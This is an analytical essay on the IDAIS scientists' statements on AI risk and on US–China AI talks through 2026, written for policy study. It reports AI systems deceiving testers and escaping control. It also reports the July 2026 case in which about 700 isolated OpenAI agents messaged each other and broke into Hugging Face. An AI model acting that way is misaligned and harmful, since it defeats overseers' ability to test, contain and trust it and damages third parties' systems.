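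The participants write their statements quickly. In Beijing, one day of technical and policy discussions led to the statement. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that participants in Venice spent the first half of the event on the statement and then showed it to policy experts, including former heads of state. In London, scientists and governance experts drafted and signed the text over three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

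The statements record no dissent, but scientists who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to attend the meetings. Bengio and Russell had publicly warned about advanced AI before the first meeting, so their signatures are not evidence that the dialogue persuaded them.

The share of signatories who held posts in China rose after the first meeting, from four of nineteen near Oxford to thirteen of the twenty-four on the organisers' list in Beijing. The second statement is therefore better evidence that Chinese experts were willing to sign these warnings.

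Some signatories are close to governments. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI safety institute, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. The dialogues therefore fall somewhere between Track II and Track 1.5.

| Meeting | Main danger | When the signatories expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse, loss of control and damage to institutions | In the coming decades |
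| Beijing, March 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Within our lifetimes |
| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control and malicious use | Possibly at any time |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and loss of control | Early signs already visible |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | Cyberattacks within a year, biological misuse soon after |

### Oxford: registration and shutdown

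The Oxford signatories thought that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control. They also thought that systems that did exactly what their designers wanted could still weaken existing institutions. They wrote that these dangers together may threaten humanity's existence.

The signatories wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including copies of models that anyone can download. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and make developers submit to independent audits. They called for "red lines" that no AI system should cross. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Developers would have to show regulators before release that their systems would not cross these lines, and for the most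 advanced models they would have to show this during training too.

These requests were ambitious, but the signatories left the hardest decisions to others, including how capable a model must be before its developer has to register it and what the red lines were. Shutting down every copy of a model requires knowing where the copies are, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

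The signatories gave only one number, saying that AI developers should spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety and that governments should fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. But they didn't define safety research, so a company could count a great deal of ordinary product testing toward that third.

The English and Chinese versions also differ slightly. In the English version, developers "should" satisfy regulators that a system is safe, while in the Chinese version they "must" prove it to get the regulators' approval, which is closer to a licensing system.

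### Beijing: five red lines

The Beijing signatories defined the red lines that the Oxford group had only called for. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others at least as capable, without explicit human approval and help.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
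- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

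The others depend on the last one, because regulators would rely on tests to learn whether a system could copy itself or attack a bank, and a system that could fool the testers would make those tests worthless.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid a system from having an ability, even if it never uses it. Developers can test for an ability before they release a model, whereas a rule about conduct, such as the one on power seeking, also requires someone to monitor the system after release. But a ban on abilities also affects useful systems, such as a program that finds and exploits flaws in a bank's software so that the bank can fix them, because a thief could use the same program. Somebody would also still have to define the words "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" in the red lines.

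The signatories also proposed that countries adopt matching rules, submit to checks by international auditors, and lose access to global markets if they fall short. The penalty would probably put more pressure on small exporting countries than on the United States or China, whose AI companies have large markets at home.

The signatories argued that such cooperation was possible because scientific and governmental coordination had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. The history of the ABM Treaty supports a weaker claim.

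### Venice: safety as a public good

In Venice the signatories called AI safety a "global public good", the economists' term for something that benefits everyone, including people who did not pay for it. Suppose a research project on controlling AI would cost $3 million and be worth $2 million to each of two countries. Neither would pay for it alone, because it would lose $1 million. If they split the cost, each would pay $1.5 million and make a net gain of $500,000. The English text from Oxford had already used the phrase, but the Chinese text had translated it as a "common interest". The Chinese version from Venice used the economists' term.

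IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states to treat safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. The United States and China could then work together on safety without either giving up that competition. But safety and capabilities may be hard to separate, because a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful to an army. The signatories did not say whether such a method should count as safety or capability.

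The first of the scientists' three proposals was for emergency preparedness. Each state would have an authority to register advanced models and collect reports of accidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The authorities would agree in advance on "tripwires", warning signs that trigger a response, and on plans for a severe accident.

The second was a "safety assurance framework", in which the amount of evidence a developer must provide depends on what its model can do. Less capable models would need only limited testing. Once a model came close to a red line, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Engineers in other dangerous industries already produce safety cases. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before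 the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, because AI systems that interact with each other may behave in ways nobody predicted.

The third proposal was for research on verification, so that one state could check another's claims about safety. The signatories mentioned audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. A claim that a model is safe is as hard to check from outside as the number of warheads on a missile, since a satellite can find a data centre but can't show how the model inside it behaves. At the Fudan workshop in March 2026, Sabrina Shih, a visiting researcher at the Safe AI Forum, was still comparing approaches to verification between China and the United States.

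Of the first three statements, this one was the most detailed about institutions, but it dropped the only number, "one third". It instead called for research funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of what the world spends on AI research and development. That wording may have been easier to sign, but it doesn't give finance ministries a figure to budget for.

### Shanghai: systems that deceive

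In July 2025 the signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. A system has the capability to deceive if it can do so when asked, and the propensity if it tends to do so without being asked. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, points out in its *Special Edition* that earlier statements had mostly placed the risks in the future. Concordia AI is not a neutral observer, since its chief executive signed the July statement.

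The signatories were more cautious about future systems, writing of "increasing evidence" that advanced ones "may" deceive people and escape control. Experiments can show that a model misleads its testers today, but it takes a further argument to conclude that a much more capable model would do so successfully and on a scale people could not reverse.

The scientists asked governments to require thorough safety tests from developers, including "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They also wanted monitoring before and after release, and research on systems that are safe by design, without protections added at the end. They called for red lines that other countries could verify and an international body to coordinate the standards.

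The Shanghai red lines prohibited certain actions by AI, whereas most of the earlier Beijing red lines prohibited certain abilities. Developers may find limits on actions easier to accept because they can still build very capable systems. But these limits depend on someone noticing what a system does, and a deceptive system would try to hide that.

The Shanghai signatories included Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the American company xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese company Stepfun. The scientists then presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and executives, as they had in Beijing. The organisers' accounts of the first four dialogues mention no similar meeting with senior American officials, and none of the five dialogues took place in the United States. Fisher and colleagues found that ideas tend to fail when they reach only one side's leaders, so this is a weakness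 unless the Western participants have other ways to reach Washington.

A few days after the dialogue, Hinton warned the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI might soon surpass humanity. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) describes scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe nodding gravely, but thinks this apparent consensus hides a "profound paradox".

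### London: attackers from outside both governments

The London meeting took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. It was about the harm that terrorists, criminals and lone individuals could do with AI, as Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports. The signatories asked states to recognise this "common threat" and commit to preventing it. They said the United States and China had particular responsibility for coordination.

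They were most worried about cyberattacks. The best AI systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and could finish in hours coding work that would take a team of experts weeks. The signatories predicted that within a year people with very few resources would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed, and could use them to shut down hospitals, water supplies or electricity grids. Unlike most of the earlier warnings, this one came with a deadline, so it can be checked in April 2027.

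The risk of biological attacks was developing in the same way but more slowly. In two years, AI systems had gone from scoring well below experts with PhDs to outperforming them at writing laboratory procedures and working out why experiments fail. The signatories feared that AI might help people design pathogens more dangerous than any found in nature.

The signatories also made more practical requests than before. They asked governments to help hospitals and utilities strengthen their defences, and asked each of the leading AI countries to learn to test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Developers would have to test models above agreed thresholds before release, and delay the release if necessary. The signatories wanted a legal agreement to enforce this, since voluntary promises were not enough. They also wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to new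 models, so that the defenders could repair weaknesses before attackers found them.

In biology, the signatories asked developers of downloadable models to research and use ways of removing the most dangerous information from training data. They also wanted every country that manufactures DNA to require screening of orders, so that nobody can buy the parts of a deadly virus. A health ministry could start work on that rule at once, which would be much harder with a ban on systems that "unduly" increase their power. But the signatories still did not say how capable a model must be before its developer has to delay its release.

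The English text is the original, and the official Chinese translation gives different figures for what is at stake. The signatories warn in English that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at risk, while the Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is probably a translation error, but Chinese and American officials could each quote the statement accurately and cite figures that differ tenfold for both money and lives.

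### Whether the change makes agreement easier

Loss of control appears only in the last paragraph of the London statement, where the signatories wrote that the problems with cyberattacks should serve as a warning about biological misuse and about later risks, including loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems. Earlier statements had also covered misuse. The Oxford signatories discussed it before loss of control, and two of the Beijing red lines were about weapons and cyberattacks. Unlike the earlier signatories, those in London made nearly all their requests about misuse.

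The earlier statements had mostly asked governments to restrain developers because the technology itself might be dangerous. A government that doubts the danger has little reason to restrain them, especially if it expects its rival to carry on developing AI. But governments already agree that terrorists should not be able to cut off the electricity, and they have cybersecurity agencies, police contacts and rules on dangerous pathogens to build on.

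Some of the measures don't require trust, because a country that protects its own hospitals is safer whatever its rival does. Others require cooperation. Suppose ten developers have models that can disable a power grid, and nine of them check their customers' identities. Attackers will use the tenth developer's model, whatever country it comes from. If that developer lets anyone download the model, nobody can take it back. The American and Chinese governments therefore have a reason to care about release decisions in each other's countries, even if both want to win the AI race.

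Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, has explained this kind of interest with a nuclear comparison. He told Euronews (2025) that rival governments "don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries" because those would not be in their interest.

However, the London signatories may have made agreement easier by leaving out the most difficult part, which is preventing harm from the systems themselves. Most of their measures keep dangerous systems away from people who would misuse them. Identity checks don't help when a trustworthy customer uses a system that is itself dangerous. Testing before release comes too late if a system escapes while its developer is still training it or using it internally. The Oxford and Venice signatories had also asked for safeguards during development.

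The London statement also contains no red lines. In Beijing the signatories had said that no system should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Two years later they reported that some systems could perform offensive operations that had once taken specialists weeks. They asked who should have access to those systems, rather than asking developers to shut them down, which the Oxford statement would have required if the systems had crossed a red line. That may be realistic, but a government could reasonably conclude that the signatories will relax a red line once systems reach it.

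Governments could adopt every London measure and continue racing each other. They could also keep using AI for their own cyberattacks, because the statement deals only with non-state actors. Similarly, the superpowers agreed in 1968 to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries while continuing to build their own.

The strongest reply is that some of the London measures would also help with loss of control. To deal with a model that deceives its developers, a government needs skilled testers and the legal power to delay a release. If China and the United States learn to share warnings about cyberattacks, they may later be able to do the same for a system that behaves strangely. But the measures would help only if governments extended the tests to deception and self-replication and applied them during training, which the London signatories did not ask them to do. The London statement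 is probably a better basis for a first agreement than the Shanghai one, but it gives governments much less guidance about loss of control.

### A scientific assessment without recommendations

Scientists also advise governments jointly through the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the evidence about advanced AI that Bengio chairs and governments support. It grew out of the British summit of November 2023, and the latest edition came out on 3 February 2026. It recommends no particular policy, so governments can endorse it without promising to do anything.

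The title of IISD's summary of the 2026 edition, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, gives a different impression. IISD, a research institute that covers international negotiations, writes that the report calls for stronger critical infrastructure and for tools to detect AI-generated content. Scientists can explain in an assessment that stronger infrastructure would reduce the harm from an attack without telling governments to pay for it or which other spending to cut. A summary can easily omit this distinction, and a minister who has read only the summary may think that the scientists have chosen a policy.

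The 2026 edition also covers dangers that the dialogues largely leave aside, such as effects on jobs. It finds that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when people can download a model. A few countries have started to turn risk-management practices into law.

In Haas's terms, the report's contributors are trying to establish causal beliefs and standards of evidence, but they lack the shared policy aim that would make them an epistemic community. The IDAIS signatories have such an aim, which makes their advice more useful to a government that already wants to act. The report may be more useful for persuading a government that doesn't want to act, because its contributors are not asking for any policy.

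### An agreement on what to study

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is a joint list of research problems in assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. It includes "metrology", the science of measurement, under risk assessment because developers in different countries cannot compare test results unless they measure the same thing.

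Research is probably the easiest thing for rivals to agree on. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to escape human control can still support a study of the risk, and may even expect it to prove them right. A shared way of measuring danger would also help with the Venice proposals, since states cannot enforce a threshold until they agree how to tell when a model has reached it. But a list of research problems doesn't commit anyone to fund the research or to stop building a system while the research is unfinished.

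The three efforts also have some people in common. Bengio helped found IDAIS and chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Safe AI Forum staff contributed to the Singapore Consensus in 2025. Governments should therefore not treat a concern that appears in all three as three independent opinions.

The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, appeared in July 2026, three months after the London dialogue. A new section near the front arranges the research priorities by policy area, which should make them easier for officials to use. Loss of control has its own heading under risk assessment, as it did in 2025.

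## From AI scientists' statements to American–Chinese agreements

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks about the dangers of AI and set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Scientists from the two countries had been asking for such cooperation since 2023. Some of them, and some experts in parallel dialogues, could reach people in government. It is much less clear whether officials agreed to anything because of what they heard.

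### The signatories' connections in Beijing

The Chinese signatories of the IDAIS statements are mostly academics and company researchers, but at least two have closer ties to the state. Xue Lan has chaired an expert committee on AI governance that the Ministry of Science and Technology set up in 2019. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, no longer speaks for the government but still addresses audiences that include ministers. In February 2026 she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published that May.

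Fu Ying also connects IDAIS with an older dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion, the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, recalled how the dialogue began. After the centre held a session on AI at a conference in Beijing in July 2019, the Brookings visitors asked Fu Ying, then the centre's chair, whether the two institutions could hold a bilateral dialogue. The first round took place that October.

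### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

The two teams had met eleven times by January 2025, usually in third countries, or by video during the pandemic. The Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, pays for the meetings. Like the Pugwash organisers, the participants relied on dinners and side conversations to build trust, and they published nothing for the first few years.

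Before the early rounds, each team sent the other written accounts of how it understood AI, including how AI systems could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, thought the accounts of failure had the most impact. An army that believes its rival does not understand these failures will expect the rival to deploy unsafe systems soon, and may cut corners to keep up. The papers showed each team that the other knew the dangers, which is the kind of evidence a state in a trust dilemma needs. Meserole believes participants used this evidence to answer people who wanted to field military AI quickly, but he did not name anyone who changed course.

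Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote hypothetical crises for the teams to discuss, such as an accident with an AI-enabled weapon. She left it unclear which country had caused the accident, so nobody had to defend their own side. Later the experts played war games in mixed teams. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices revealed what it feared most.

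In August 2024 the teams published a joint glossary of AI terms. Xiao said they were encouraged by the example of the five official nuclear powers, which had published a nuclear glossary in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. Dong Ting, another Tsinghua participant, explained that the experts looked for common definitions and, when they discussed "meaningful human control", also compared the reasons why Chinese and American experts understood it differently.

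The participants never agreed on how capable AI would become. Ryan Hass of Brookings had the impression that the Chinese team was more sceptical about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies doubted that current methods would lead to it, while Xiao said that scientists in China were divided. Both teams could still agree that humans should control nuclear launches, because they only had to accept that machines make mistakes. The IDAIS warnings about loss of control depend much more on what future systems will be able to do.

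### A dozen other dialogues

Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied these talks at the research organisation GovAI, cites Concordia AI's count of twelve unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. Some people, such as Fu Ying, have been involved in more than one, so the dialogues are not twelve independent routes to government.

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel asked seven former officials who had taken part in talks with China and six participants in unofficial dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for official AI talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

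The groups were tiny and Kimmel recruited them largely through personal contacts, so the poll cannot show who is right. Each group may be generalising from its own experience. The dialogue participants have met colleagues who keep returning to the talks. The former officials remember agreements such as the one in 2015, when both governments promised not to help their companies by hacking to steal trade secrets. That agreement did not last long, and neither government trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended.

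### Access in Beijing and in Washington

IDAIS participants showed their Beijing and Shanghai statements to serving Chinese officials. American participants in the Brookings dialogue mostly reach the U.S. government through former officials. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been under secretary of defense for policy under President Biden, and Hass and his colleague David Edelman had also served in government. Former officials know who should receive a paper and how to write it, but their contacts lose much of their value when the other party wins the White House. Kahl described the dialogue's achievements in public ten days before Donald Trump's second inauguration.

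In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Hass said he had met scepticism about unofficial dialogues both inside and outside government. Edelman replied that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study, but that outsiders can do that work and governments can then adopt or disown the ideas. Edelman did not think, however, that an unofficial group could ever claim better access than official negotiators.

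Under Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American voice on the AI talks. There is no public sign that scientists from the dialogues advise him. In September 2026 Kimmel was still urging both governments to consult outside experts and move closer to the unofficial dialogues, which suggests that the governments and the dialogues were not yet working together.

Chinese experts had a more visible role, though it is harder to interpret. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called on the American and Chinese governments to revive their official AI talks, and four months later they agreed to do so. Zhao may have helped persuade Beijing, but the sequence would look the same if officials had already decided and wanted an expert to test the idea in public. Historians face a similar problem with Millionshchikov, who proposed thin missile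 defences after his government had said it would discuss limits.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. Hass called the Biden administration's attempt "shambolic". The diplomats had not prepared properly, so the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results.

At a meeting in Lima in November, Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle would still allow AI to analyse radar data and recommend a launch to a president who has only minutes to decide. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on specific red lines and detailed ways to assess the risks, and to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

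The governments held no further formal talks on AI risk until 2026.

### The agreements of May and September 2026

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to open AI talks. Bessent listed the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment. He said the AI talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader agenda, in which the two countries would compete to be safest and "check brakes before setting off".

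The talks began more than two months later than Bessent had expected. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence at the end. China's Commerce Ministry later called this the two sides' first dialogue on AI.

Xi visited Washington that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House listed two results for AI: a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms both and reports that the next round is set for November. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua kept calling it artificial intelligence.

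An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and disabled a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might think the United States had attacked them. Xiao had warned in May that people could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. American officials could call promptly to explain what had happened, but Chinese officials might not believe them, because a government that had ordered such an attack could also claim it was an accident.

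A crisis channel also requires the other side to answer. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the American defense secretary called his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel, or what each government would have to tell the other.

玉渊谭天, a Chinese state-media commentary account, spoke to people involved in the negotiations and to core participants in unofficial dialogues. A person close to the Chinese negotiators said that time had been very short in September, so the governments planned to take up such details in the November round. In the account's view, they should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one side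 failed to report. More countries should also have a voice, in its view.

### Shenzhen and the November round

On 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen will advance the dialogue. He expects the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

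Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying the pledge both to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions". If a commander sent a hundred drones into battle to choose their own targets, the commander's order might be enough under a pledge limited to "major military actions", but the broader wording might require a person to approve each attack. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

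Chinese state media did not report the pledge in their main account of the meeting. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to always remain under human control. Trump listed super intelligence among areas for cooperation, after farm products and energy. Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's description, but Xi presented human control as something the countries should ensure. Xi may have agreed to the military pledge in private, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound like a commitment. The pledge is therefore weaker evidence of a joint policy than the September agreement, which both governments announced.

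It is also uncertain whether the November round took place. Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account of the summit mentions a separate session, and there is no clear public report of one. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the round. By early December the governments had published none of the definitions, reporting rules or deadlines that the round was meant to discuss.

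### Competition continued

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. The most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200. That day a reporter asked Mao Ning about a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) quotes her reply that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form small, exclusive groups.

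Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership. These positions are consistent, because the channel does not slow any company down, whereas a limit on model capability could slow the leader most. None of the terms announced in 2026 requires an AI company to register, change or delay a model, although IDAIS signatories had asked for all three in some form. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the difficult questions that the September summit left unresolved.

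Bessent insisted that the military pledge had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. The Venice signatories had hoped that states could cooperate on safety while competing over capabilities, and Bessent seemed to be trying to do both. But if he regards the American lead as a safety measure, Chinese officials have reason to suspect that his safety proposals are meant to protect it.

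Some former American officials defended the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). A government can therefore join a dialogue about shared danger to gain an advantage over a competitor.

### What the experts proposed and what governments accepted

Several official commitments resemble proposals that experts had already made.

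| Subject | Earlier unofficial work | Official result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | The Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed on it | Biden and Xi endorsed it in November 2024 |
| Non-state actors | London signatories made it their main concern in April 2026 | Bessent named it as an aim in May, but neither government announced a joint measure |
| Warnings about incidents | Chinese experts proposed them in May 2026 | Both governments agreed to a channel in September |
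| Testing before release | IDAIS signatories had asked for it since 2023 | Bessent expected an exchange of methods, with no reported result |
| Humans in military decisions | The Brookings and Tsinghua teams discussed it repeatedly | Bessent reported an agreement in November |
| Red lines for AI systems | Beijing signatories listed five in March 2024 | None |

Participants have claimed credit most openly for the nuclear principle. Kahl said that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on it and were proud that the two presidents had endorsed it. Forrest, who paid for the meetings, went further and credited the glossary with the progress. The order of events fits these claims, since the teams used a scenario about AI and nuclear weapons early in the dialogue and published the glossary three months before the Lima meeting.

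But official work could also account for the result. The United States had already committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions, and Schneider observed that the US government had published policies on military AI while the participants were still waiting for Chinese ones. According to Kimmel, the two governments also discussed nuclear command and control directly in 2024. Neither president had much to lose by agreeing, since few leaders want a computer to be able to start a nuclear war.

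If the dialogue made a difference, it was probably in Beijing. Tsinghua's experts could have explained to their government what American specialists meant by human control and assured it that the proposal was not a trap. No Chinese official has publicly confirmed that they did. Xiao claimed less than Kahl or Forrest. She said the participants had achieved their original aim of understanding each other better, but tension between the countries had limited their progress.

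Bessent's military pledge also resembles views expressed in the Brookings and Tsinghua discussions. Lu recalled that nearly everyone in the war games had stressed the need to keep a human in the loop. The IDAIS scientists can claim less credit for this pledge, because most of their requests concern AI systems in general and the companies that build them.

### Whether Bessent took his aim from the London statement

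The London signatories worried most about non-state actors, and so did Bessent four weeks later. The signatories finished their statement on 19 April 2026, but it is unclear exactly when the organisers published it, so Bessent and his staff may not have been able to read it before he spoke in May.

Even if the statement came out first, the resemblance would be weak evidence of influence, because governments wanted to keep dangerous technology from terrorists long before AI. Suppose a treasury secretary who had listened to the London scientists would have a 90% chance of naming non-state actors as his main concern, and one who had never heard of the scientists would have a 60% chance. Someone who initially put the probability of influence at 50% should raise it only to 60% after hearing the secretary name that concern.

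A shared proposal that was more unusual would be stronger evidence of influence. If Bessent had also called in May for DNA screening and early access for defenders, as the London signatories did, coincidence would be a poor explanation for the overlap. The terms the governments announced in September include neither measure.

Bessent's aim also suits American interests. Kimmel writes that critics of Beijing complain about the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A rule that kept powerful models from non-state actors would be harder on Chinese companies that release their models this way than on American companies that keep theirs on their own servers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May against using AI security as a general excuse for restricting open-source models. An American official could therefore favour the aim because of the shared danger, because it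 would hold back Chinese companies, or both.

The evidence that the experts influenced the incident channel is stronger. In May, Xiao and Cai both called for communication about AI incidents, and the governments agreed to it four months later. The Venice signatories had already proposed accident reporting in 2024. But rivals have used hotlines since the Cold War, so Bessent, who concentrated on the channel in his talks before the summit, could have had the idea without the scientists.

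### Other reasons to agree in 2026

The scientists kept meeting throughout the two years when their governments held no formal AI talks. IDAIS participants met in Venice and Shanghai, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams continued their rounds of dialogue. Since these dialogues were active both during the gap and when the governments started talking again, they cannot fully explain why the official talks resumed.

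One candidate is Mythos, an AI model that the American developer Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent think tank in Beijing, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly AI was advancing and why managing its risks had become a global problem.

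Mythos may also explain why Bessent and the London signatories had the same concern, since both could have been reacting to news of it without either influencing the other. The signatories were worried about AI systems of this kind, and Bessent's staff would have known about such systems from American companies and agencies.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. The break-in came too late to explain why Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks in May, but it could explain why they added an incident channel in September. That month, Kimmel cited agents that had escaped and hacked companies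 as a reason for the governments to act, and the Chinese state-media account named escaped models as something the two governments should report to each other.

The break-in may have helped the scientists too. The Shanghai signatories had warned of such behaviour a year earlier, and Haas expected leaders to turn to experts after a crisis. If officials did turn to the scientists, there should be records of meetings or requests for advice from August and September, but none is public.

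Trade diplomacy best explains the dates of the two governments' 2026 agreements on AI. They made or reported each one around a meeting between Trump and Xi, and those meetings were largely about trade. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) lists the incident channel alongside tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, a two-month extension of the trade truce and Chinese purchases of American coal. The September summit produced no major breakthrough, and Kimmel warns that both governments may want to add another item to a thin list of results without intending to do much about it.

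The leaders wanted something to announce and could have chosen larger soybean purchases, but Mythos and the break-in had made AI safety urgent, and experts had already described several things the two governments could do about it. The governments would probably have opened talks in 2026 even if the scientists had never met, but the dialogues may have given them a clearer idea of what to discuss, especially in Beijing, where experts such as Xiao published specific proposals just before the May summit.

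A dispute over another issue would show how much the two governments value the AI talks for their own sake. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military affairs, law enforcement and climate change. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have to decide what happens to the trade truce. If the truce collapses but the AI dialogue continues, trade diplomacy will seem a much less important cause of that dialogue than it does now.

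## How the AI case differs from the nuclear one

Several people have proposed copying Pugwash for AI. In 2023, *AI's Pugwash Moment* called for a movement of scientists, philosophers and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI. Anne-Marie Slaughter, who had directed policy planning at the US State Department, wrote it with Fadi Chehadé, who had led ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses. Scores of AI guidelines already existed, so they expected the movement mainly to connect the people working on them. They wanted AI governance modelled on that of the internet, which several self-governing bodies run together, but they thought AI also needed an institution that could act quickly.

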